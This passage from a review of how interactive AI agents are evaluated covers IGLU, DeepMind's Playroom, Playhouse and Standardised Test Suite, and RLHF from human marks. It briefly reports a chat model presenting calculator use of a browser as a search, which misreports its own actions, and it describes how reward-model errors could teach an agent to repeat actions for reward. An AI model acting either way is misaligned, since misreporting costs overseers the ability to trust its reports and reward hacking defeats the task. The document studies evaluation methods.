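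There is too little data to support or refute a correlation. If judges chose between two agents at random, a split of 10–7 or wider would happen about 63 percent of the time, and 9–6 or wider about 61 percent. Brain Agent's F1 was about 70 percent higher than the baseline's, but it won their direct comparison by a single vote. If judges really preferred Brain Agent to MHB-Pegasus 59 percent of the time, the organisers would have needed roughly 120 comparisons of those two agents, instead of 17, to distinguish that preference from chance.

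IGLU's judges had to pick a winner even when both agents had failed, which probably made the results noisier. Some of those votes were probably close to random, and random votes pull every result towards an even split. BASALT's judges could call a draw, and in 2021 they usually did. Mohanty and colleagues recommend a neutral option for future studies.

The comments are more informative than the votes. None of the agents completed the tasks or met the judges' expectations. People complained that the agents did not respond, acted imprecisely or ignored instructions. All three agents sometimes ended their turn without doing anything.

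The published comments give only limited evidence of why people preferred one agent to another, since Mohanty and colleagues selected four per agent as representative. Brain Agent generally did something and tended to follow at least part of the first instruction. One judge got the three blue blocks they wanted, though facing the wrong way. MHB-Pegasus came "rather close" to the target in one game but could not remove its wrong blocks, and in another it kept building in the middle no matter where the judge told it to build. The baseline had much the same faults, including placing three red blocks on the wrong side of the zone. The comments don't clearly explain why the baseline beat MHB-Pegasus. The two agents differ mainly in how they translate instructions into commands, so a near tie would be unsurprising.

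Some of these complaints concern things that F1 does not measure. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic metric ignores shifts in position, even though people gave specific instructions, especially when correcting the agent. Under their published algorithm, an agent that builds the right shape in the wrong place gets the same score as one that builds it in the right place.

In the automatic test, agents also never have to deal with their own mistakes from earlier turns, because it uses conversations between people and starts each episode with all the earlier blocks in their correct positions. In a live game, the person often has to base the second instruction on whatever the agent did after the first. When the judge with the blue blocks asked Brain Agent to fix their direction, the agent began placing and breaking blocks at random. The other agents also did some sensible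 things in the first few turns and then got worse. An agent could improve its F1 considerably without getting any better at following corrections.

However, live play did not test everything in the original plan, because all three agents came from the building task, which did not involve asking questions. When an architect gave an unclear instruction, the agent guessed or did not respond, and the architect had to work out from the blocks what it had misunderstood.

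### Later building partners

Most later work on the original game, including work by Jayannavar and colleagues, has kept the automatic score and tried to make it fairer. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated IGLU's paired live games with newer builders, although language models can now both hold the conversation and plan the structure.

*Talking-to-Build* (2025) is a user study of how a Minecraft interface that includes a language model affects players' performance and experience. This is different from judging which of two agents builds better. For example, a player may finish a better house with an assistant that often misunderstands them, if its mistakes are quick to fix, but may also enjoy the game less.

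*MineCEraft* (2026) compares language models with human participants as construction engineers. In one task, the builder has to make a wheelchair-accessible house for an elderly person, with a single level, no stairs and doorways at least two blocks wide. A program could check each requirement, but comparing the result with one target structure would make little sense because many different houses would meet them all. In another task, the client asks for a three-room house and then wants four rooms, but doesn't say how much of the existing house to keep, so the builder has to work that out.

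## DeepMind's Playroom: one set of agents, several kinds of score

Before IGLU's live games, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had compared automatic scores with human judgements on a much larger scale. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), its researchers trained several versions of one agent and scored them in four ways. They measured how well each version predicted human actions, used programs to check its performance on simple tasks, asked people to judge recordings of it, and had people play with it live.

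### The room and the game

The Playroom is a simulated L-shaped room containing furniture and toys. Every episode has a new layout, with objects drawn at random from a set that includes rubber ducks, hairdryers and helicopters in ten colours. A player usually has to walk around to see everything because of the L shape. Each player controls a robot that can move, pick things up and send typed messages.

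One player is the setter and the other is the solver. The setter receives a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a suggestion to mention colours or positions. The setter then looks round the room, makes up a request that fits and types it. The solver sees only the request and has to carry it out or answer it. The setter ends the episode once satisfied or once the solver will clearly fail. Otherwise it ends after two minutes.

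Because of the prompts, the recordings covered a planned range of skills, but people still chose the objects and the words. Paid contractors played 610,608 episodes and came up with 320,144 different requests. Partners sat apart so that they could communicate only through the game, and they swapped roles every half hour.

Even simple requests could be ambiguous. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard beside the table. Abramson and colleagues count this as a success because the keyboard fit the description, although the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane.

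### Four versions of an agent

The researchers first used the recordings to teach the agent basic competence, and left learning from human judgements for later. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts before there is a success to reward.

The simplest version learned only by behavioural cloning. A second version was also trained to decide whether an image and a request came from the same episode, and whether a particular coloured object was in view.

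A third version added practice in the Playroom. One copy of the agent played the setter and another the solver, and the solver earned reward when a separate network classified it as human. But early in training, the setter copy often made impossible requests. For the fourth version, the full agent, the researchers therefore replaced the setter copy with a recorded human setter in half of the practice episodes.

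They also trained two versions of the agent by behavioural cloning, one without vision and one without language input, which show how far an agent can get by guessing.

### Predicting what a person did

The easiest score to compute is the loss used in training. The researchers held back some human recordings and measured how well each agent predicted the actions in them. If the agent gave probability p to what the person did at some moment, that moment adds −ln p to the loss. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so a lower loss means better predictions.

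The two versions that had practised in the Playroom had a worse loss than the two that had not, but they were better at carrying out requests, so selecting agents by loss would have rejected the best two.

One likely reason is that the loss gives similar weight to actions of very different importance. An agent can predict almost every step a person takes towards a duck and still fail by grabbing the robot next to it. The loss also doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes, a skill the third and fourth versions had practised.

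### Six tasks that a program can check

The next method used scripted probe tasks, which have fixed instructions and a program that detects success. In Go, the agent has 30 seconds to get within a metre of a named object. In Lift, it has to raise the right kind of object above one metre, and it fails if it picks up anything else first. In Position, it has to put one object within a metre of another. In the other three tasks, it has to say what colour something is, whether an object is in the room, or how many of something there are. The researchers typically ran each agent 1,000 times per task. The averages in the last column give the six tasks equal weight.

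| Player | Go | Lift | Position | Colour | Exist | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 84% | 93% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Full agent | 69% | 79% | 37% | 57% | 72% | 28% | 57% |
| Practice, no recorded setters | 64% | 76% | 32% | 47% | 61% | 32% | 52% |
| Cloning and visual tasks | 47% | 55% | 19% | 43% | 69% | 34% | 45% |
| Cloning only | 35% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 59% | 27% | 28% |
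| Cloning only, no vision | 17% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Cloning only, no language | 19% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 7% |

The results for the agent without vision show that some of these scores mean little. It was right 56 percent of the time about whether an object existed, because the answer was "yes" in about half the episodes. On Count it scored 28 percent, the same as the full agent, so the full agent's score is no evidence that it could count. The most common answers were zero, one and two, so an agent that had learned to say small numbers would often be right.

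Probe tasks are better suited to controlled experiments because they can test a specific request that live setters would rarely happen to make. To test whether an agent could combine ideas it had learned separately, the researchers removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes containing an orange duck from the training data, but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. When they then asked the agent to lift an orange duck, with other ducks in the room as distractors, it did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

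The researchers trained each version twice and used the probe scores to choose which copy to keep and when to stop training. The human judges saw only the selected copy of each version, so some of the difference between two versions could be due to luck in training.

### Recorded episodes with a replayed setter

The researchers also asked people to judge recordings. To make them, they took human games held out of training, rebuilt the same room and put the agent in the solver's place. They replayed the original setter's messages and movements unchanged, whatever the agent did. This let them give every agent the same requests and generate episodes in large batches without anyone present.

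A replayed setter can't respond to the agent, so the researchers left out two prompts that depend on a response, one for handing something to the setter and one for doing two things in a row. The setter's robot could also get in the agent's way or move an object the agent needed. This was rare and could only lower the agent's score.

Judges saw the episode from the solver's point of view, along with the messages. They went backwards and forwards through it by moving the mouse left and right, so a judge could skip a long walk across the room and then check whether the robot had picked up the right toy. The researchers cut out everything before the request and showed at most 60 seconds after it. When the solver said something, they ended the recording five seconds later, because only its first answer counted.

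The interface originally let judges draw a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. This was slow, and different judges drew inconsistent curves, so the researchers simplified the judgment to a yes-or-no decision, with a mark when the agent first succeeded. The timing of these marks was later useful for training software to predict the judges' verdicts.

An episode counted as a success if it had a mark at any point, so an agent that put a duck on the bed and then knocked it off would pass. IGLU's organisers dropped a similar rule after it favoured a nearly random builder. The rule makes more sense here, because a human setter would have ended the game when the duck reached the bed, whereas a replayed episode ran for the full two minutes. An agent that reached the right result by chance would still benefit from the rule, but the handicapped agents' scores suggest this seldom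 happened.

With roughly 10,000 judged episodes for each agent, the success rates were:

| Solver | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Human players | Over 90% |
| Full agent | 57.0% |
| Practice, no recorded setters | 46.8% |
| Cloning and visual tasks | 37.3% |
| Cloning only | 20.1% |
| Cloning only, no vision | 2.3% |
| Cloning only, no language | Under 5% |

Judges also scored the agents as setters. A request had to fit the prompt and what the setter had seen so far. If a setter asked for a blue teddy bear without first looking around, it failed even if the room contained one. The agent without vision succeeded 17.8 percent of the time as a setter, compared with 2.3 percent as a solver, since some requests make sense in almost any room. When the full agent played both roles, judges marked both the setter and the solver as successful in 39.6 percent of episodes.

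### Live games

The last method was closest to what the researchers wanted to measure. A person played the setter as in the original games, responding to a prompt, watching the agent and deciding when to stop. This method was slower because each person could play with only one agent at a time and could not fast-forward.

In 27,895 live episodes, the four agents had success rates close to those from the replayed games and ranked in the same order. The full agent succeeded 59.0 percent of the time overall, 60.1 percent on instructions and 57.3 percent on questions. Abramson and colleagues suggest that it did slightly better than in the replayed games because a live setter can step out of the agent's way.

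However, people other than the setters judged these games afterwards, from recordings, using the same interface as before. The close match therefore shows that replacing a live setter with a replayed one made little difference for short, single requests, but not that an outside judge would agree with the person who made the request. In the aeroplane and keyboard case, the setter might have called the result a failure.

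### How often judges agreed, and why people fell short

The researchers collected several verdicts on some episodes and checked how often a single verdict matched the majority. For human players, the study's table gives 92 percent for solvers and 88 percent for setters, though the main text reverses the two figures. For the full agent, both rates were about 88 percent.

This agreement is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because each verdict presumably helped form the majority it was compared with. If three judges had tossed coins, 75 percent of their verdicts would have matched the majority on average. Human solvers also succeeded so often that a judge who passed every attempt would usually have been right. The researchers therefore calculated agreement separately for successes and failures and averaged the two, which gave 88 percent for human solvers and 86 percent for the full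 agent.

Human players score below 100 percent partly because judges disagree. Two judges may differ on whether a ball is "near" a chair, or one of them may have misread the request. Players also make mistakes. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a later test suite, reports a review of 100 cases in which judges had failed a human player. The review attributed 59 to the player, including 25 in which the player didn't attempt the task, and 41 to the judge, who had made a mistake, been very strict or faced an ambiguous answer.

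People averaged only 80 percent on the probe tasks. They received no feedback on whether the program had accepted their attempt, and their idea of a finished task did not always match the program's rules. On the Position task, where they scored 65 percent, a player could leave a toy where it looked near enough without knowing that the limit was one metre.

An agent's score is therefore hard to interpret without the human score. The full agent's 37 percent on Position is 57 percent of the human rate, while its 28 percent on Count is only a third of the human rate. But dividing by the human score can overstate an agent's ability. Every human failure is counted as a limit of the test, even when the player wasn't trying, so an agent could reach "human level" and still do worse than an attentive person. The adjustment also doesn't remove lucky guesses. On Exist, the agent that could not see scored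 70 percent of the human rate.

### Where the rankings differed

The four main versions rank in the same order on the average probe score, the recorded ratings and the live games. Each addition to behavioural cloning helped. In the recorded ratings, the gaps between versions are about ten points or more, far larger than the sampling error of roughly one point.

Individual probe tasks were less reliable. On Count, the version with cloning and visual tasks came first of the four, and the full agent came third. On Exist, the same version beat the one that had also practised in the Playroom. If the researchers had relied on these two tasks, they might have concluded that practice helped little.

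The probe average also made the weakest agents look too similar. The cloning-only agent scored eight points higher than the agent without vision, but judges passed it about nine times as often. This is partly because questions about whether something exists, which are easy to guess, make up a sixth of the probe average, while their prompt accounts for only about 2 percent of the human games.

### The Playhouse in 2021

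The follow-up study, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, moved to the Playhouse, which has several connected rooms. Each five-minute episode had about four requests. Some setters could invent requests without a prompt, and one asked the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock.

The new agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), learned by behavioural cloning and by matching images to language. Its training did not include a network that rewarded it for passing as human, and no longer used hidden information from the simulator about which objects were in view.

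In the live evaluation, the setters themselves now judged whether each interaction had succeeded. MIA succeeded over 70 percent of the time, 75 percent of the rate for human solvers. (The study's abstract gives MIA's success rate as 75 percent, but the results section and DeepMind's announcement, *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021), both give the lower figure.) MIA's rate can't be compared directly with the 59 percent from 2020, because the rooms, requests and judges had all changed. In a fairer comparison, MIA was trained on the old Playroom recordings and beat the earlier behavioural cloning agent by an average of 20 percent on the single-room probe tasks, although the earlier agent had used the simulator's hidden information.

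The losses were even more misleading in the Playhouse. Agents whose training stopped when the loss on held-out recordings was lowest always did worse, both on the probe tasks and with people, than agents trained for much longer. Researchers often stop at the lowest point because a later rise suggests that the agent is memorising its training data. Larger agents also did better with people than smaller ones, although their held-out losses were about the same.

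Scores on the probe tasks improved as the agents and datasets grew, despite the errors in the automatic checks. The Interactive Agents Team concluded that better agents generally have better losses and probe scores, but that improving either does not guarantee that humans will judge the agent to be better.

Human evaluation had its own limits. The setters were cooperative and did not look for requests the agent would fail, so MIA's success rate measures its performance in fairly friendly use. Live testing also took many hours, and two agents never faced quite the same test because setters chose their own requests. Setters might also gradually change what they asked for, so a later agent could score higher just because its requests were easier.

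## The Standardised Test Suite: recorded openings, judged endings

The Interactive Agents Team trusted live evaluation but could not run it often enough. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, testing one agent live in the Playhouse took about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or more than 180 hours of play, with an average of 3.5 requests per episode.

A second problem, which more hours would not have solved, was that nobody controlled what people asked for. Setters tended to give weaker agents easier requests. This is natural, since there is little point in asking an agent to build a tower of books if it can't find a book, but it can distort the comparison. In the invented example below, one agent is better than the other at both easy and hard requests.

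| | Success on easy requests | Success on hard requests | Share of easy requests | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Stronger agent | 95% | 60% | 50% | 78% |

The weaker agent gets the higher score because people went easy on it.

Scripted probe tasks and the loss on held-out recordings avoid this problem by giving every agent the same test, but both had given the team misleading results in 2021. In 2022 the team introduced the Standardised Test Suite, which keeps the human judges but replaces the live setter with a recording.

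### From a recorded game to a score

The team searched recordings of two people playing together for moments typical of the behaviour it wanted to test. It chose ten scenarios for each of 16 categories of request, 160 in all.

To test an agent on a scenario, the software rebuilds the same house and replays the opening of the recorded game. The agent receives what the human solver saw and read, but does not yet control the robot. The opening can still matter, because an agent with a memory, such as MIA, the team's main agent at the time, may remember a pillow that the solver walked past. Once the request arrives, the agent takes control of the robot and continues alone.

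The software records ten of these continuations per scenario. They differ because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. Judges then mark each of the 1,600 recordings as a success or a failure, and the agent's score is the proportion of successes.

In the replayed games of 2020, every agent also received the same requests. But the agent controlled the solver's robot from the beginning, so agents could be in different parts of the room when the request came. The suite removes this difference and stops the recorded setter from getting in the agent's way.

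In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The agent has to find the yellow candle, identify the candle to its right, fetch a pillow and touch that second candle with it. Which candle is on the right depends on the viewer's position, so it helps that every agent starts from the human solver's position. DeepMind's summary of *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* shows a successful attempt and a failed one, in which the agent picks up the yellow candle instead of the pillow and touches a cushion instead of the candle.

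If the judges pass seven of an agent's ten continuations, the agent scores 70 percent on the candle scenario, which adds 7/1,600, or about 0.4 percentage points, to its overall score. In live play, the agent would probably get one attempt at this request, and no other agent would face it.

### Scores by kind of request

Because each category has the same number of scenarios, the team could also compare agents on one kind of request at a time. A developer whose agent has improved overall can then see, for example, that it now places objects better but still can't count them.

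The breakdown also helps identify guessing. As on the probe tasks, the score of an agent without vision shows how much of a sighted agent's success in a category might be luck. This check is less necessary for requests like the one about the candle, which an agent will hardly ever carry out by accident.

However, small differences within a category mean little. Each category score comes from 100 judgements. For an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points if all its attempts are equally likely to succeed. But ten attempts at one scenario give less information than single attempts at ten different ones. At the extreme, if an agent either always passes a scenario or always fails it, the ten attempts count as one and the error rises to about 14 points. For the whole suite, the same calculation gives an error of between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

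These errors concern how well an agent would do on other requests of the same kinds. When two agents face the same 160 scenarios, much of the luck in the choice of scenarios affects both equally, so the suite is better at comparing agents than at measuring any one agent's performance.

Human players succeeded only about 73 percent of the time, which is another reason not to read too much into an agent's absolute score. In the review of human failures described earlier, the team attributed many of them to judges' mistakes or to players who had not attempted the task. If that sample is typical and judges never passed a player who had failed, correcting for the judges alone would raise the human score to about 84 percent, and also leaving out the players who made no attempt would bring it above 90. Setters were more generous in the 2021 live evaluation, where MIA's results imply a human success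 rate of roughly 93 percent. A score of 60 percent on the suite therefore does not mean that an agent would satisfy 60 percent of live requests.

### Agreement with live evaluation

The suite is useful only if it ranks agents much as the people who play with them do. The team therefore compared the suite, the probe tasks and the log probabilities of human actions (the loss with its sign reversed) with live scores for a set of agents. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column of the table converts this into the approximate share of pairs of agents that both measures would put in the same order, assuming that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, where 50 percent is the share expected by chance.

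| Measure | Rank correlation with live scores | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 | 73% |
| Log probability of human actions | 0.46 | 66% |

So a developer who used the suite to choose between two agents would disagree with live evaluation about one time in five, compared with one time in three using log probabilities.

The team had judged the quicker measures more favourably two years earlier. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reported that its evaluation methods generally agreed on the ranking of agents, though it also noted the problem with the loss. But the four agents in its live evaluation differed so much in performance that almost any reasonable test could have ranked them. Developers usually have to choose between two similar agents, which is harder.

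The suite's advantage is also less certain than it looks in the table. The study does not report how many agents it compared, but its significance levels imply about 19. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite, and from about 0.25 to 0.85 for the probe tasks. All the measures ranked the same agents, which makes the comparison more reliable than these wide ranges suggest, but some of the suite's lead over the probe tasks could still be luck.

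The correlation of 0.81 may be too low because the live scores have faults of their own. If setters went easy on a weak agent and the suite correctly ranked it lower, the disagreement would still reduce the correlation. It may instead be too high if the comparison included handicapped agents, such as the one without vision, because they are easier to rank than serious candidates.

The agents were also variants of one family. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulated robot test's agreement with reality depends on which controllers the researchers compared, so a test that ranks familiar controllers correctly may misrank one that behaves differently. The same applies here. An agent built on a large language model, for instance, might use dialogue to get through a live episode in a way that none of the MIA variants could, so the 0.81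 is weak evidence of how the suite would rank it.

### Where the time went

The suite took less than a sixth of the human hours of a live evaluation. The team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25 percent fewer judges, or about seven times as many agents per judge.

Most of the saving probably comes from judging fewer attempts, and less of it from letting judges skip through recordings. A live evaluation covered about 7,700 requests, nearly five times the suite's 1,600 continuations. If the live total counts only playing time, people spent about 86 seconds on each request. At a sixth of the total hours, the suite would take about 69 seconds per continuation, which is only a little less.

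The suite needs fewer attempts than live play because it gives every agent the same requests. In live play, some of the difference between two agents comes from what people happened to ask each of them, and that takes many episodes to average out.

Human judges remained the main continuing cost. DeepMind hoped to automate their work too, and *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) later tested software trained on the suite's judgements.

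### A setter who cannot answer

A recorded setter can't respond to anything the agent does after the request. If someone asks for the ball to go in the box and there are two balls, a good solver might ask which one. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), when the team collected feedback for training later agents, its instructions to judges used almost exactly this exchange as an example of behaviour to reward. In the suite, nobody will reply, so an agent that waits for an answer will probably fail, while one that picks a ball at random has a fair chance of passing. MIA did sometimes ask clarifying questions, so this limitation mattered, though probably only slightly at the time.

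Handing something over is awkward to test for a similar reason, so the replayed games of 2020 left it out. A later version of the suite includes several requests to hand over an object, including a violet candle, but a judge can presumably see whether the agent brings the candle to the right place and not whether the two players manage the exchange.

The suite also tests one request at a time. A request can contain two steps, such as putting the grapes on the dining table and then the lemon, but the setter can't change the second step after seeing the first. In a live episode, the agent may have to deal with its own earlier mistakes, such as a lemon it dropped behind the sofa. In the original suite, two people produced the opening, so the agent always starts from a situation that a competent solver left behind. IGLU's automatic test had the same limitation.

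Live scores include all of these things, yet the suite still agreed with them fairly well, perhaps because the interactions involved little conversation. In the human games described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, the solver's messages averaged about two words. Most exchanges were a request followed by an action or a short answer, which is what the suite tests. The agreement should weaken for agents that can plan a task with a partner or negotiate over what the partner wants.

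One remedy is to replace the recording with a trained setter that can respond. The team tried training such setters, though as partners for agents to practise with, not as part of the test. This is difficult because a setter's requests have to be coherent, possible and varied. Using a trained setter in the test would also bring back some of the original problem. Once the setter reacts, two agents that start from the same opening soon face different conversations, and differences in what the setter asks can again affect their scores.

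### When the scenarios stop being hard

A fixed set of scenarios also stops distinguishing between good agents once they pass nearly all of them. The first 160 scenarios were especially prone to this, because they came from ordinary games between people and nobody had picked them to be difficult for agents.

So the team collected new scenarios. For later agents, it used 162 drawn at random from games in which people had tried to think of requests that the agent would struggle with. The team also found candidates in games where a second person watched the agent and took control of its robot when it was clearly failing. The software recorded each change of control, which helped the team identify requests worth adding to the suite.

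Choosing scenarios because an agent failed them biases the test against that agent. Some of the failures will have been bad luck, and others will reflect weaknesses peculiar to that agent. A new agent with different weaknesses will tend to do better on those scenarios even if it is no better in general. Drawing at random from deliberately hard games reduces this bias, because the setter chose each request before knowing whether the agent would fail. Some bias remains, because setters aimed their requests at what they believed that agent was bad at.

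Harder scenarios may also agree less well with ordinary use. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares agents that had practised with trained setters and agents that had practised with recorded ones. The two groups did equally well in live play and on the original scenarios, but the agents that had practised with trained setters did significantly worse on the 162 new, harder scenarios. This makes the new suite more useful for finding weaknesses but less useful as a substitute for live evaluation. The correlation of 0.81 is for the original suite.

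Replacing scenarios also costs money. Scores on the new and old sets are not comparable, so the team has to rerun earlier agents and pay judges to watch them. At first, software could not do this judging. Du and colleagues report that a purpose-built software judge was right about 85 percent of the time when new agents attempted familiar requests, close to the roughly 88 percent for humans. On new requests it was right half the time, no better than chance.

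### Old openings for new chat models

OpenAI has since used the same basic design to predict how its chat models will behave after release, and its results give some idea of how much harm old openings do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, keep everything up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Other models, not people, then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same checks on the new model's real conversations to see whether the predictions were right.

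Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so any method that accounts for this will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

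The researchers also separated errors caused by old openings from errors caused by the simulation. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and conversations begun with GPT-5.4 itself. The difference between these results shows the effect of using an older model's openings. Any remaining difference from real use comes from the simulation, for instance from tools that behave differently when a conversation is replayed. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for GPT-5.4 using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, where the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, old openings would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of 2.5 at most.

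This is mildly reassuring for the suite. The Playhouse is a simulation, so a replayed opening recreates the original situation far more exactly than OpenAI could. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and people probably used them in similar ways. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that old conversations may not match how people use a more capable model, and suggests using the most recent ones. OpenAI's method also generates only one reply, so, like the suite, it leaves out what the person would have done next.

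### Restarting a real room

The suite depends on putting every object back exactly where it was, ten times per scenario for every agent. The Interactive Agents Team accepted that this is probably not feasible outside a simulator. Someone testing a real robot would have to put the candles, the pillow and the robot back in place by hand before each attempt, and small differences would remain.

Robotics researchers can now partly avoid this problem. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) surveys methods that give a video model the first camera image from a real scene and the robot's instructions. The robot's control program chooses an action, the video model generates what the camera would see next, and the two steps repeat. Every program can therefore start from the same image without anyone resetting the scene. The predicted success rates do not always match the real ones, but according to the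 survey, they are useful for ranking programs.

*SC3-Eval* (2026) combines this approach with human judges, who watch videos of real and generated attempts in random order and at the same resolution, and answer three yes-or-no questions about each. Mixing the videos makes it harder for judges to hold the generated ones to a stricter standard, unless visual glitches reveal which ones they are.

The study then checks whether success rates in the generated attempts predict the real ones. The correlation uses 21 points, one for each combination of seven versions of the control program and three criteria. Pooling the criteria could make the method look more accurate than it is. If every version finds one criterion easy and another hard, the generated and real rates will correlate even if the videos put the seven versions in the wrong order. *SC3-Eval* partly guards against this by also reporting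 how badly the generated videos misorder pairs of results, which is closer to what a developer choosing between two versions needs to know.

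## Agents trained on human judgements and then judged by humans

The Standardised Test Suite used human judgement only to test agents. In November 2022 the Interactive Agents Team published *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which also used human judgement to train them. People marked good and bad moments in recordings, a reward model learned to predict the marks, and an agent was trained to earn a high reward from the model. People then judged that agent in recordings and in live play.

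### Marking progress and mistakes

Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips was better. Such comparisons are hard in the Playhouse, where the agent might be stacking books in one episode and answering questions about candles in another. Starting both episodes from the same point helps only briefly, because the two attempts soon diverge.

The team therefore had judges compare moments within a single episode. A judge watched the recording from the solver's point of view and clicked wherever the solver made progress or a mistake. For the request to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the judges' instructions counted picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as progress. Mistakes included picking up something else, saying something irrelevant and knocking over other objects. The setter hadn't mentioned knocking things over, so the marks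 could include expectations that a program checking the duck's final position would miss.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups this method with reward sketching, the curve-drawing method that the team had abandoned in the Playroom. With marks, judges only have to agree on whether things got better or worse, not on how much.

The judges made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one judge. The episodes total about 30,000 hours of play, compared with the ten hours of feedback that BASALT allowed.

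### From marks to a reward

The reward model assigns a number U, called the utility, to everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given moment. Take an earlier moment 1 and a later moment 2. If the judge made only positive marks between them, the model should prefer moment 2, and the chance it gives to that preference is

σ(U₂ − U₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₂ − U₁))

This is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for two clips, applied to two points in one episode. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

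- only positive marks between the moments: −ln σ(U₂ − U₁)
- only negative marks: −ln σ(U₁ − U₂)
- no marks: C × (U₂ − U₁)², where C sets how much this case counts

The team left out pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The "no marks" case keeps the utility steady when nothing important is happening, so an agent can't gain much utility by wandering around.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility. The table shows how this might work for the duck, with invented utilities.

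| Event | Judge's mark | Utility afterwards | Chance the model gives to the judge's preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter makes the request | – | 0.0 | – | – |
| Solver picks up the duck | Positive | 1.0 | 73% | +1.0 |
| Solver drops it in the hall | Negative | 0.2 | 69% | −0.8 |
| Solver picks it up again | Positive | 1.1 | 71% | +0.9 |
| Solver puts it on the shelf | Positive | 2.5 | 80% | +1.4 |

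The rewards add up to 2.5, the total change in utility. Dropping the duck cancels most of the reward for picking it up, so an agent gains little from repeating the two. But this depends on the reward model's accuracy. Here the second pick-up adds slightly more reward than the drop removed, and a larger error of this kind could teach an agent to keep dropping the duck and picking it up again, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its lagoon.

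Rewarding progress matters because the training method reduces the weight of a reward by 4 percent for each step of delay. If the agent chose its actions 3.75 times a second, as MIA did, a reward's weight halved with about every four and a half seconds of delay. Human pairs took 39 seconds on average to deal with a request, so a single reward at the end would have had almost no influence on the agent's first moves.

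The disadvantage is that the agent may become short-sighted. The team warns that it may avoid an action that judges have often marked as a mistake, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. For example, an agent may have to put several wrong objects on the floor before it can fetch a book from under a pile.

The reward model also needed examples of failure. Some came from the agent's real mistakes, including games in which a second person took over its robot and corrected them. The team made others by pairing a recording with the wrong request or replacing the solver's words, which it did for about a third of the episodes.

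Real failures seem to be important for training reward models. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three recent robot reward models with human judges. When ranking pairs of attempts, the models agreed with people 72 to 77 percent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent for using tools, where guessing would give 50. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, and found that altering successful recordings was a poor substitute. DeepMind had both kinds of recording.

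### Results on hard scenarios and in live play

The new agent started as a copy of the cloned agent. It then trained in rebuilt houses with replayed recordings of human setters, while continuing to learn from human demonstrations.

Judges passed the agent trained on human judgements significantly more often than the cloned agent on the 162 hard scenarios. With 71 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it also beat a cloned agent with 165 million. This is useful because an earlier agent of the larger size had been too slow for live play. However, the smaller agent was also trained with millions of human marks, extra practice and a separate reward model of about its own size, so the two agents did not have equal resources.

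In live play, setters judged 89 percent of the new agent's attempts successful, significantly more than for the cloned agent. Human solvers succeeded about 96 percent of the time, so the agent failed about three times as often as people did. (The study gives the agent's score as both 92 and 93 percent of the human score.) The new agent also finished tasks sooner than the cloned agent, and improved more at physical tasks than at answering questions.

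### Training on the scripted tasks instead

The team also trained agents with reinforcement learning on the six scripted probe tasks, using the programs' evaluations as the reward. These agents did well on the probe tasks but poorly when people judged them on the 162 scenarios.

This may be because, by a rough count, only about 30 of the 162 requests in the list of scenarios ask for something the probe tasks cover, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. Nearly 40 ask for a tower, a row, a triangle or some other arrangement. Others are harder to define, such as "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", because the robot can't eat.

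The control used scripted rewards instead of human judgements, and it also covered far fewer tasks. An agent trained on human judgements of the same six tasks might have been equally narrow. But covering more tasks is much of the reason for using human judgement.

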